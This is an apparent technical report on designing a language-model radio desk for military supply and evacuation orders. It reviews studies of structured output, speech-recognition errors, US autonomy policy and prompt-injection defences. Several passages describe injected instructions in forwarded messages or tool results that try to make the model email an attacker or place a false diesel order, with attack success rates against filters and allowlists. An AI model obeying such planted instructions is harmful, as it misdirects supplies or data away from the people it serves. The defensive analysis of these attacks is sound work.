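Shavit also reports a lower figure, 8.8%, for the share of ordinary tasks blocked by the version that exempts lookups. That figure leaves out calls that the code flags without blocking, such as those with an unexpected value. The attack figure of 4.3%, however, assumes that the system withholds every flagged call. On that assumption, the version blocks 27.6% of ordinary tasks, which is the figure to compare with the 4.3%. Shavit reduced this to 21.1% by having a second model review the flagged calls, which took about 3.6 seconds per call. The second model approved none of the harmful calls.

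Most of the protection in these tests came from the list of tools. Checking the order of steps disrupted ordinary work the most, because such work often departs from a planned order. Lookups are exempt because reading the user's own data does no harm unless the assistant then writes or sends something, and the code still checks those steps. The support desk could likewise exempt its weather forecasts and save its strictest checks for ambulances and supplies.

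The built-in filter caused no loss in one set of tests and a loss of more than 20 points in the other, so neither figure would be a safe estimate for a new tool. The samples in *NOMOS* are also small. Each control had 48 ordinary runs, so the filter's loss is ten runs and the gate's is four. The gate's result of zero under attack is more reliable because it comes from 288 runs, but all of them used the same kind of attack.

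Shavit replayed logs from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but in a small live trial with a current model, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The attacks were fixed in advance, so this is only weak evidence that the problem is fading. *AutoDojo* generated attacks against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and 8.2% succeeded despite a filter that stopped every fixed attack. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

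A fixed list like the desk's should give less protection than these tests suggest when the harmful action is one that users sometimes need. If the assistant in the networking task had used a permanent list that included sending email, the attacker's email would have gone through. The desk could narrow its list for each request by having the soldier tap a button for the task. An injected instruction could then still tamper with the resupply order, but couldn't change the order into a call for an ambulance.

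### What US military policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets United States policy on autonomy in weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover the support desk, but it describes in detail what military testers have to establish. It would become relevant if the brigade connected the same model to a weapon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is broader and would cover a supply tool, because it requires every AI technology that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

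That memorandum, dated 5 June 2026, also ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to express concern about a rapid update and ask how the department would manage the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The revision was due in early September but had not come out by late that month, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the Indian news agency IANS's account of a Washington Post report. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

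International rules give testers less guidance. IANS also reports that in September the American and Russian delegations removed wording from a draft UN text that would have required autonomous weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable". The November talks in Geneva produced no binding rules, and the countries agreed to spend two more years on proposals, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

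A closed list would help a developer meet several of the requirements in the 2023 directive. AI capabilities must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testing must cover those uses. A task schema comes close to listing them. The interface must make clear which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and removing a function from the executor's allowlist is a very clear way to switch it off. A weapon must keep its engagements within the time and area that the operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input. An executor can enforce much of this with range checks like those on the desk's resupply form, if its time and position data are correct.

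Lists also make it easier to see what has changed. After a software change, the Department of Defense requires testing to identify any new "operating states", meaning values that describe the system's status. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system can move between states may require retesting the whole system. A tester who compares two versions of a schema can find every added task or permitted value in minutes. The tester must search separately for states that the schema doesn't record, such as the depot's stock or a half-finished order.

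The directive's broadest requirement is much harder to meet with a list. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. A list limits what an adversary can make the system do, but testers still have to measure how often the model chooses wrongly when someone tries to mislead it. They also have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could arise from a sequence of commands even if each one passed review. Nor does a list guarantee human judgement over the use of force. A list containing only a command to fire would be very easy to review, but the model might still decide when to fire.

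Predictability is not enough on its own either. The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. A desk with an empty list would be perfectly predictable but unreliable, because it could not act on any call. A closed list fits the memorandum's definition of controllability better. That definition is the ability to monitor a system and correct it, and every command leaves a short record in a known format. The definition of steerability concerns a system's internal behaviour, which the executor's list does not change because it acts outside the model.

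A schema review could mislead testers most when the vendor replaces the model. Every task, field and permitted value may stay the same, so a comparison of the schemas would show no change, although "we're nearly dry up here" might now bring diesel instead of water. The directive requires monitoring to detect changes in a system's design or surroundings that call for more testing. The Pentagon may not always do this. In October 2026, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The survey covered officials from ten military AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

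## How often do models pick the right task and fill it in correctly?

A brigade that replaces its model has to measure again how often the new one turns requests into the right orders. A program can check whether the output follows the required format, but checking whether the content is correct takes someone who knows what the requester meant. Researchers usually write the correctly completed form for each test request in advance and compare the model's output with it.

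Papers report the share of requests that got the right task, the share of fields with the right value, or the share of forms with everything right. A brigade should care most about the share of fully correct forms, since an order with four correct fields and a wrong grid reference still goes to the wrong place. Many papers report only task and field accuracy, which are higher.

### Plain words and jargon

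In *Simplifying the Complex*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Banerjee (2025) tested whether people could configure a military simulator by talking to it. The test used 1,000 records of ship traffic around New Orleans on one day in 2022, taken from the system that ships use to broadcast their identity, position, speed and course. Banerjee used a language model to help turn the records into dialogue, once in plain words and once with maritime jargon and informal phrasing. Three models then had to rebuild the records from the dialogue.

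Format validity was 100% for GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemma-7b and 94% to 95% for Llama3-8b, whatever the wording. With plain wording, content was nearly all right too. Every model identified all the vessel types, and they got 94% to 99% of the statuses (such as "underway") before any added checking. Jargon changed the results completely:

| Model, with jargon | Vessel type right | Type right, with added check | Status right | Status right, with added check |
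|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24% | 73% | 65% | 79% |
| Llama3-8b | 34.5% | 48% | 40% | 38% |
| Gemma-7b | 3% | 49% | 16% | 39% |

The records store vessel type and status as code numbers, but people describe them in words. Someone might call a type 31 vessel a "tug", a "towing vessel" or a "ship assist vessel", and the model has to match each of these terms to 31. A wrong code fits the format as well as the right one, which is how Gemma-7b could score 100% on format and 3% on vessel type.

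The added check used a knowledge graph, a network of facts about which values exist and which belong together. Software compared each rebuilt record with the graph and described any rule the record broke, so the user could clarify the request. This helped two of the models a great deal, but Llama3-8b's statuses became slightly less accurate. Even in the best result, more than a quarter of the vessel types were wrong.

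All three models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a tool built today would perform. The gap between plain wording and jargon is more useful, because it shows that a test in plain English can miss most of a tool's errors. The support desk avoids part of the problem by using names such as "diesel_litres" instead of code numbers, but the model still has to recognise whatever the soldiers call diesel.

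Banerjee also found that models got 10% to 15% of dates wrong when rewriting them in a standard format, and about 5% of conversions from feet to metres. Ordinary code does these simple conversions exactly, so the desk's model could copy "eighteen hundred today" into the form and leave the executor to compute the date.

### How a wrong task spoils the whole form

De Alba (2025), in *Enabling On-Premises Large Language Models for Space Traffic Management*, tested models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, for users whose security rules bar them from commercial services. The tests used 405 written requests for jobs such as tracking or searching for objects in orbit. There were nine types of request, each with its own form, and the forms had 7 to 32 fields, with an average of 15.9. A typical request named a target, two sensors, a start and end time, a priority and the number of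 observations per hour.

The tool's model first picked the type of request, then filled in the form for that type. If a model picks the wrong type, it fills in the wrong form, and the order is useless however carefully it does so. For example, if the support desk's model labels a request for forty cases of rations as a vehicle recovery, the form has a field for a registration number but nowhere to enter the rations.

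| Model | Right type | Right fields, once the type is right | Forms wholly right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 100% | 98.8% | 83% |
| Falcon3-7B | 94.3% | 94.3% | 37% |
| Falcon3-7B, compressed | 89.4% | 90.9% | 19% |
| Granite-2B | 70.1% | 89.0% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 98.6% | under 1% |

The estimates in the last column come from a calculation explained below, and the other figures are De Alba's.

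Llama-3-8B sorted only 0.7% of the 405 requests correctly, which is three requests. Its excellent field score counts only those three, so it can't show that the model would have filled in the other 402 forms well. The results are therefore not clear evidence of a cascade in which poor sorting wastes good form-filling.

The sorting score of below 1% is also odd, because picking one of nine types at random would be right about 11% of the time. A score that low suggests a systematic fault. The model may have written its labels in a form the software didn't accept, or kept choosing the same wrong type. Constrained decoding, which De Alba's models did not have, would fix the first fault but not the second. A developer who sees a score like this should read the wrong answers before rejecting the model.

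The compressed version of Falcon3-7B, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, scored about five percentage points lower than the original on choosing the task type and three and a half lower on filling in the fields. Most of the extra errors were structural, such as missing fields. An army that wants to run a compressed model on a vehicle's computer would have to test that version, because the original's scores would be too high.

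### From right fields to right forms

If the model gets each field right with probability p, and errors in different fields are independent, the chance of a wholly correct form with n fields is:

```
P(form right) = P(type right) × p^n

Mistral-Small, 16 fields:   1.00  × 0.988^16 = 0.83
Falcon3-7B, 16 fields:      0.943 × 0.943^16 = 0.37
```

A model that gets 98.8% of fields right would still make at least one mistake in about one form in six. Longer forms are more likely to contain a mistake. At the same accuracy, about 92% of 7-field forms would be entirely correct, but only about 68% of 32-field forms.

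Errors probably aren't independent, because one confusing request can cause several. With 16 fields and an error rate of 1.2% per field, the average form has 0.19 wrong fields. If no form had more than one error, 81% of forms would be entirely right. If the errors were concentrated in as few forms as possible, nearly 99% would be entirely right. The estimate of 83% is therefore close to the worst case, and the true figure could be considerably higher.

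Results from air traffic control suggest that models get individual fields right more often than whole forms. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that monitors conversations between controllers and pilots, identified the intent of 95.2% of messages. Its F1 score for field values, which falls when the system misses true values or adds false ones, was 91.4%. It scored 68.9% on SFA, a combined measure that normally requires the intent and every field to be right.

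The support desk's resupply form has only five fields. If the model always picked the right task, it would need to get 99.8% of fields right for 99% of the forms to have no errors. With 16 fields per form, it would need to get 99.94% right.

### A newer model and spacecraft commands

Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026), in *OrbitTAMP*, tested much newer models on commands for one spacecraft to approach, inspect and leave another. Each model turned each command into a form recording the operator's priorities, any limits, a sequence of manoeuvres from a list of 13, and their durations and destinations. It had to leave blank anything the command did not state, for other software to work out later. An answer counted as exact only if the whole form was right.

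The team wrote each correct form first and then used templates to put it into words, so that the right answer was never in doubt. They used 100 commands to develop the prompt. Another 100 described new missions in the same styles, and a final 100 used a terse radio style that had not been used in developing the prompt. For example, a command to circle the target at close range began "Circumnavigate target, near-field."

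| Method | Development commands | New missions, familiar wording | New missions, radio wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75% | 78% | 70% |
| Ministral3-8B | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Hand-written rules | 92% | 92% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Terra, the only frontier model in the test, made six errors in 300 commands. The two small models, with roughly eight and nine billion parameters, got more than a fifth of the forms wrong. The choice of model therefore still matters when the task list is fixed.

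The hand-written rules were an ordinary program that looked for known phrases and numbers. On familiar wording, they easily beat both small models. If a brigade could train every caller to use a script, it might not need a language model. The rules failed when the wording changed, which is what a language model is supposed to handle.

Takubo and colleagues then added a checker to Qwen3.5-9B. The checker looked for invalid entries and, for a few common patterns, compared the sequence of movements in the form with the one in the command. When it found an error, it sent the model a description and prompted it for a corrected form. With up to two corrections, exact answers on the development commands rose from 75% to 88%. Allowing up to five did not help further. Most of the remaining incorrect forms were valid but had the wrong meaning, so the checker did not flag them.

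Generating several answers and asking the model to choose one helped much less. With three answers and no corrections, Qwen3.5-9B reached 76%. Five answers were more likely to include the right one, but the model was no better at picking it.

The team also compared the full system with direct generation. When GPT-5.6 Terra received only the command and the physical situation, with no form or list of manoeuvres, it rarely produced a flight path that matched the command. This was partly because it used up its 3,000-token limit without answering on 45, 44 and 69 commands in the three sets. When it received the form and the list but still had to write the whole plan in one step, it matched the command far more often, so the fixed structure accounted for much of the improvement. Splitting the work into stages mainly helped the system find flight paths that better suited the operator's priorities.

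Later checks did not catch every misunderstanding. With the hand-written rules and radio wording, the full system produced a flyable path for 85% of commands. The path did what the operator had asked for 60% of commands, while for the other 25% the spacecraft would have flown safely but carried out the wrong mission.

### Real radio traffic

Models have done far worse on air traffic control messages than on commands built from templates, which are tidier than speech. Air traffic control messages are a better test because, much like military radio traffic, they are short, full of numbers and often contain several instructions.

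*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 ground control messages from Singapore's Changi Airport. The models had to choose one of nine actions, such as "hold" or "taxi", and extract the relevant details. GPT-5.1 got everything right in 42% of messages and Gemini 3 Pro in 26% when working from clean written transcripts. Gemini scored slightly higher on a measure that gave partial credit, so a buyer who looked only at that measure could have picked the model that got fewer messages entirely right.

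*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) later tested models on 500 messages from American and European air traffic. GPT-5.4 found exactly the right set of actions in 49% of messages, and in 44% it also got every required detail right. The models often lost conditions. "Climb to FL350 after RIVER" tells a pilot to climb only after passing the point RIVER, so a form that includes only the climb records a different order. The desk's resupply form has no field for conditions, so even a perfect model would have to drop "but only if the bridge is open".

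These scores understate how well the models interpreted the messages. GPT-5.4's prompt defined the fields but gave no worked examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it marked exactly the same words as the human annotators. Many answers contained the right compass heading but in a neighbouring field. Adding rules and examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 41% to 61% wholly correct, and training on similar messages raised the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 3% to 60%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from unfamiliar conventions, which a developer can teach. Even in the best of these results, however, the model made an error on almost two messages in five.

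Mekerishvili, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with strict matching in *Structured Command Extraction from ATC Communications Using Open and Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They tested Llama 3.3 on 496 messages from a Dutch air traffic simulator. Automatic scoring gave an F1 of 0.91, but it marked "Climb to" as wrong where the answer key had "Climb", and "128.4" as wrong where the key had "128.400". When the team scored the answers by meaning, F1 rose to 0.95. A field with a short list of permitted values avoids this problem because it leaves only one way to write each answer.

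Some of the errors were real. The model turned "KLM one triple nine" into KLM139 instead of KLM1999. When a controller said "KLM eight eight, correction KLM one one eight eight", it kept the mistaken KLM88. It also changed a radio frequency from 123.705 to 123.770, although the transcript was correct. The team notes that software could catch the wrong flight numbers by checking them against a list of nearby aircraft. The support desk could check vehicle registrations and route names in the same way. A wrong digit in a grid reference is harder to catch, because the wrong reference usually still points to a real place inside the brigade's area.

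### Errors from speech recognition

These results are all based on written text, but the support desk takes calls by radio. Mekerishvili and colleagues repeated their test with transcripts from Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. The standard version got about 35% of words wrong, and a version trained on air traffic recordings about 15%. By automatic scoring, F1 fell from 0.91 with human transcripts to about 0.8 with the air traffic version and 0.7 with the standard one. In one message, the recogniser transcribed "eight one november" as "eight two november", and the instruction went to the wrong aircraft.

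The drop was even steeper at Changi. Chang and colleagues connected five openly available speech recognisers to GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. It had got 16% of messages wholly right from clean transcripts, but got 0% with every recogniser. A stronger model and a recogniser trained on local speech should do better, as the Dutch results suggest. Still, an army can't predict from a test on typed requests how its radio desk will perform, because a single misheard digit can spoil a form.

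Listing likely values in the prompt can undo some of this damage. When the Dutch team gave the model a list of nearby flights, F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.07, and it rose most on the worst transcripts. The desk's software could similarly list the units on the radio net and the brigade's named routes.

### Serious errors and missed corrections

An accuracy figure treats all fields alike, but a wrong priority on a ration order is a nuisance, while a wrong location for an ambulance can kill someone. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang and colleagues asked 40 air traffic controllers to rate how serious different errors would be, and used the ratings as weights. They then combined the fields so that correct minor fields could not make up for a wrong important one:

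```
score = exp( sum of w × log(m + 0.00001) / sum of w )

w = the weight of a field
m = 1 if the field is right, 0 if it is wrong
```

The paper's new score gives a form with everything right a 1. In the paper's examples, naming the wrong controller gave a score of 0.39 and a wrong altitude gave 0.02. An ordinary weighted average gave the same errors 0.92 and 0.68, which makes the wrong altitude look like a fairly good answer. The new score also correlated better with controllers' judgements of the outputs (0.68) than a standard F1 score did (0.44). A brigade could get weights for its own forms by asking medics, drivers and supply clerks.

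The desk relies on callers to notice errors when it reads back an order. Pilots also repeat instructions back to controllers, and the same researchers tested whether language models could spot mistakes in these readbacks. They wrote 1,000 examples, 700 of them with an error. Without worked examples or special training, six models correctly judged whether the readback was right 71% to 79% of the time, only 1 to 9 points above the 70% that a program would score by always answering "wrong". Three small models trained for the job reached 93% to 95%.

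A second model could therefore help check the support desk's orders, but only after training. It would also need a separate source for the caller's words. If it received the same transcript as the first model, and the speech recogniser had turned "forty" into "fourteen", both models would output fourteen cases.

### Stress, noise and missing details

None of these experiments used soldiers in combat. Even the Dutch recordings came from a simulator, where trained controllers used standard phrases and the audio was clearer than real radio. A frightened soldier beside a running engine may shout, leave words out or change the request halfway through. *OrbitTAMP* also tested only commands for supported kinds of mission, so its 98% result doesn't measure performance on requests outside the list.

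De Alba made every test request state its values exactly, so that each had one right answer. Even so, two of the models invented plausible start times, apparently because the forms contained separate times for the whole job and for its parts. De Alba acknowledges that real requests are often ambiguous or incomplete.

The support desk's form makes this kind of error more likely because all five fields are compulsory. If a sergeant says only "we need water at four five one, eight eight seven", constrained decoding forces the model to fill in a quantity, deadline and priority that nobody gave it. An order with invented values, such as 500 litres by 18:00, would pass every check.

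The brigade could fix this by adding the value "not_stated" to each field, much as *OrbitTAMP* let its models leave fields blank. The desk would then ask for the missing details in fixed wording before it placed the order. This requires another radio exchange, and the sergeant may sometimes have to repeat a detail that the model missed. Testers would need to include incomplete requests and count an invented quantity as an error, even if it is sensible.

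## Does a required format make the model's answers worse?

When the desk's model gets a ration order wrong, it may have misread the request, or having to write a form may have caused the mistake. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether a required format makes answers worse. Most of their tests use mathematics and logic puzzles, which take more reasoning than a ration order.

### The 2024 study and its critics

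In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models on three reasoning tasks: school mathematics problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The models answered in ordinary prose, in prose that a second step converted to a format, or directly in a format the prompt requested. Some also answered in "JSON mode", a setting that makes a model produce valid JSON.

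Required formats often lowered scores. When school mathematics prompts asked for JSON with set fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 76.6% to 49.3% and LLaMA 3 8B's from 74.7% to 48.9%, although Gemini 1.5 Flash's barely changed. GPT-3.5 scored lowest on the name puzzle in JSON mode, at 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in prose. Every one of these JSON replies put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before working through the puzzle.

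Formats sometimes helped when the task was to choose from a list. When Gemini had to pick one of 49 diagnoses for a patient, its score rose from 41.6% in prose to 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible answers prevented mistakes. Choosing one of the support desk's five intents is more like picking a diagnosis than solving a mathematics problem.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, criticized the study on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured output and so has an interest in the result. Kurt's main complaint was that the prose and JSON prompts differed. One JSON prompt told the model "You must use the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Tam and colleagues had also used a second language model to find the answers in the outputs. On one set of saved prose outputs, this gave a score of 57%, compared with 35% for a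 strict text search.

Kurt then reran the three tasks on LLaMA 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all three: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%.

*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, December 2024), a replication, confirmed Kurt's results for LLaMA but not for GPT-4o-mini. On the swapping task, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in prose and 89.8% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores fell to 92.7% in prose and 65.9% with the schema. Poor prompts therefore explain much, but not all, of the original finding.

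### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A developer who uses constrained decoding normally also describes the format in the prompt, so comparing the results with free answers can't show which of the two makes the answers worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects by comparing free answers, answers with a format requested in the prompt, and answers with both the same request and constrained decoding. It tested six downloadable models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as the formats.

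| Condition | Right answers | Outputs in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 61.5% | no format requested |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Same request, with constrained decoding | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Asking for the format lowered scores by 4.2 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format they examined. In 36 of those 39, the effect appeared with the request alone.

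The accuracy figures include right answers in a broken format, but an executor can't run an order it can't read. If validity and accuracy were independent, about 32% of outputs would be both valid and right without format enforcement, and about 51% with it. The desk would therefore gain far more usable orders from enforcement than it would lose to the 1.6-point drop in accuracy.

Requiring a format seems to make answers worse mainly by changing how much of its reasoning the model writes out. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted outputs were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions. Right answers became wrong most often where the format had shortened or lengthened the text the most.

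One remedy is to let the model reason first and format its answer afterwards. In one version, the model answers in prose, and a second call converts the answer to the required format. Compared with writing the formatted answer directly, this significantly improved results in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened them in 2. In the other version, the model writes a hidden reasoning trace before its visible output. This improved results in 43 combinations but worsened them in 11, so the second call is the safer choice.

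Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored almost as well when the prompt asked for a format as when it didn't, and sometimes better. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with enforced JSON, but with enforced XML its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it often wrote a placeholder instead of the answer. A brigade that changes the format of its forms should therefore repeat its accuracy tests, even if it keeps the same model.

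### When masking can't do harm

Nguyen and colleagues divide constraints into three kinds. Format constraints fix the answer's structure, such as the brackets and field names in the desk's forms. Validity constraints rule out impossible answers, such as a grid reference with five digits. Reasoning constraints control how the model works towards its answer, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

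The proof that masking can't make the right answer less likely holds only if the prompt, reasoning and expected format stay the same and the schema permits that answer. It also depends on counting an answer as wrong if software can't read it in the expected format.

The proof doesn't apply when a soldier reports an unexploded shell to the desk, because no form permits the right answer. The mask doesn't change the model's reasoning if the model reasons freely and the mask starts only with the form. It may change the reasoning if the model writes it in a field inside the form, because the mask applies there too.

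The proof also shows that masking helps only when it removes something the model might otherwise have written at some point on the way to the right answer. If the model would have followed the format perfectly without the mask, masking changes nothing.

In experiments with ten models, validity constraints gave the most consistent gains, up to 17.4 points. The 17.4-point gain came from Llama 3 8B on the name puzzle, where enforcing the format alone had added nothing. In one example, the model correctly listed the last letters of four names as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". When the schema required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa".

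The desk's six-digit pattern could restore a dropped digit in the same way if the model had received all six. If the speech software transcribed only five, the pattern would force the model to add a made-up digit.

Format constraints helped most when a model rarely produced readable JSON by itself. With format and validity constraints together, Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on school mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues counted correct JSON as a failure if the model had wrapped it in Markdown code fences, so a line of code that removes the fences could achieve some gains of this kind.

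Reasoning constraints gave mixed results. The "step by step" opening slightly helped most models, but Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6% on competition mathematics.

### Where the 2026 papers agree and differ

Both papers attribute most of the loss to the prompt and the kind of output it requests, and find that models usually do better when they reason before they format. The papers disagree on whether enforcing the format then causes a small loss or a gain. Much of this disagreement comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues accept a right answer in a broken format, while Nguyen and colleagues reject it, which is closer to what an executor does. The masks also differed because Lee and colleagues enforced formats on the reasoning as well as the answer, a case the proof doesn't cover.

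"The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*, attributes the loss in quality to enforcing a format rather than requesting one. If the proof is right, any loss from enforcement must come from something outside its conditions, such as masked reasoning, a different scoring rule or a fault in the engine. For example, crude masking made Mistral 7B worse at mathematics in Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev's tests. An army should therefore test its own model and engine together, with enforcement on and off.

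The prompt can matter more than where the model reasons. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues without examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B solved 2% of the name puzzles when it reasoned inside enforced JSON and 71% when it reasoned freely first. Kurt got 77% from the same model with reasoning inside enforced JSON, using a prompt that included a worked example in the right format.

### Hard tasks and forced function calls

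Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a required format makes answers worse when the task is already close to the limit of what the model can do. None of the four models in the main tests did significantly worse on school mathematics when a format was required. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in prose and 88.7% in JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens before finishing. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan raised the token limit enough to prevent this.

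A required format may slightly reduce even a very strong model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on another set of competition problems, but the difference was only seven problems out of 133.

One of Fan's tests resembles the desk's design more closely, because it also made the model respond directly with a function call. GPT-4o-mini's score on hard problems fell from 60% to 10% in that test, because it filled in the function's values without writing any working first. Ordering rations takes much less working than those problems, so the school mathematics results are probably a better guide to how much accuracy the desk would lose.

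Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where a schema limits which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested that case with small models that had to choose one of ten tools or none. Restricting the output to the listed names made the choice more accurate whenever a tool was needed. When the right answer was to choose none, the restriction lowered accuracy by up to 29.5 points, even though "None" was listed.

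### What reasoning first costs in delay

A model may need very little reasoning to make a function call. Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, gave two small Qwen2.5 models 200 requests, each with two to four functions to choose from, and varied how many reasoning tokens they could write before making the call.

| Reasoning allowed | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
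| None | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| 32 tokens | 64.0% | 82.5% |
| 256 tokens | 25.0% | 18.0% |

Most of the gain came from choosing the right function. In the smaller model, 32 tokens of reasoning cut the share of requests that went to the wrong listed function from 30.5% to 1.5%. With 256 tokens, that share rose to 28.0%, and another 18.0% of outputs named functions that weren't on the list. Models trained to reason at length may not have this problem, but the results show that a sentence of reasoning can be enough to choose the right function.

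Geng and colleagues measured about 16 milliseconds per token without constraints. At that speed, a 60-token form takes about a second, 32 tokens of reasoning add half a second, and 256 tokens add about four seconds. A sergeant on the radio would hardly notice the half second. Separate calls for reasoning and formatting take longer because the second call must also process the first one's output. Lee and colleagues report that this uses roughly twice as many tokens.

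Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that needs only one call. The model reasons freely until it produces the token that would normally end its output, and the engine then begins to enforce the required format. This added fewer than 15 tokens. On school mathematics, this method with constraints on the final answer scored at least as well as reasoning inside JSON for every model they tested.

The software needs a separate token limit for the reasoning, or the model may run out of tokens before it writes the form. In one run reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B had its reasoning mode on and a total limit of 256 tokens. It used all of them on reasoning, wrote no final answer and scored 8.4%.

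The brigade could start without any reasoning, then allow about 30 tokens of it and compare the share of fully correct forms on the same recorded requests. If the share doesn't rise, the desk can leave the reasoning out and avoid the delay.

### Keeping the reasoning away from the executor

Letting the model reason in unrestricted text restores the freedom that the desk gave up when it left out the remarks field. Measured in "free bits", 32 unrestricted tokens allow almost ten times as much freedom as the whole resupply form. The added freedom does no harm as long as no software acts on the text.

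Suppose a caller says "we're nearly dry up here", and the model's reasoning includes a draft order for diesel before its final order for water. If the executor searches the whole output for anything that looks like an order, it may find the draft first and send diesel. The draft could pass every check, because diesel is on the list and the unit may be allowed to draw it.

An attacker could exploit the same mistake. A forwarded message might contain a complete, correctly formatted order for diesel at point 37. Even if the model quotes the order only to explain why it should be ignored, an executor that reads the reasoning will find a valid order. If the executor receives only the final form, the attacker has to change the model's choice, which is harder.

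The application should cut the output at the exact token where the engine began enforcing the form, and pass on only what follows. Searching the text for a marker such as "FINAL ORDER" is less safe, because the reasoning or a quoted message could contain the same words. The desk can keep the reasoning in a log for people who investigate errors, but shouldn't read it to the caller or attach it to the order.

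With two calls, the second has to read the first call's reasoning, so a planted instruction can still influence which form it chooses and what it puts in the fields. The second call can also add errors when it converts the first call's answer to the required format, as Tam and colleagues found with LLaMA 3 8B. The application should also give the second call the sergeant's original words, so that it can take the grid reference from them rather than from the first call's summary.

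## What happens to a request that fits no listed task?

A model can't give an answer that its schema doesn't permit, however well it reasons. Suppose the sergeant calls the support desk and says, "Two wounded at the bridge, nothing can land there, the water trucks could bring them out if the road is open." A clerk would understand this at once. The request involves three of the desk's five tasks (medical evacuation, resupply and route status), but it doesn't fit any of their forms.

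With constrained decoding on, the model still has to complete a form. It will probably produce something like this:

```
{
  "intent": "medical_evacuation",
  "location": "448902",
  "frequency": "38.650",
  "patients": 2,
  "precedence": "urgent"
}
```

Only the number of patients came from the sergeant. The model made up the grid reference, the frequency and the precedence because the form requires them. It left out the warning about landing, the water trucks and the condition about the road because the form has no place for them. If the made-up grid reference lies inside the brigade's area, the executor accepts the order, and the evacuation unit may send a helicopter to a place where it can't land.

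The other two forms don't get the wounded picked up either. A route status call only looks up information, so it does no direct harm. A resupply call sends more water to the bridge.

### What the forced choice hides

Suppose the desk's software scores each intent by its complete name, and for comparison also scores the answer "none of these". Removing that answer changes the probabilities as follows:

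| Answer | With "none of these" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.80 | not available |
| Medical evacuation | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Route status | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Resupply | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The other two tasks together | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The five listed tasks have a total probability of 0.20, so the software divides each task's probability by 0.20. This raises evacuation from 0.12 to 0.60. The result appears to favour evacuation, even though the model had assigned most of the probability to no listed task fitting.

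Having the desk query any choice that scores below 0.70 would catch this case, but not every case like it. If the model gave 0.98 to "none of these" and 0.015 to evacuation, the listed tasks would share the remaining 0.02, so evacuation would be rescaled to 0.015 / 0.02 = 0.75 and pass. The rescaled score only compares evacuation with the other listed tasks, so a request that fits the list even less well can get a higher score.

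A forced format can also leave a model no room to refuse a request that it would otherwise turn down.

The remedy is to add the no-match option that the desk's schema still lacks:

```
no_match
    reason    unlisted_task | several_tasks | condition | unlisted_value
```

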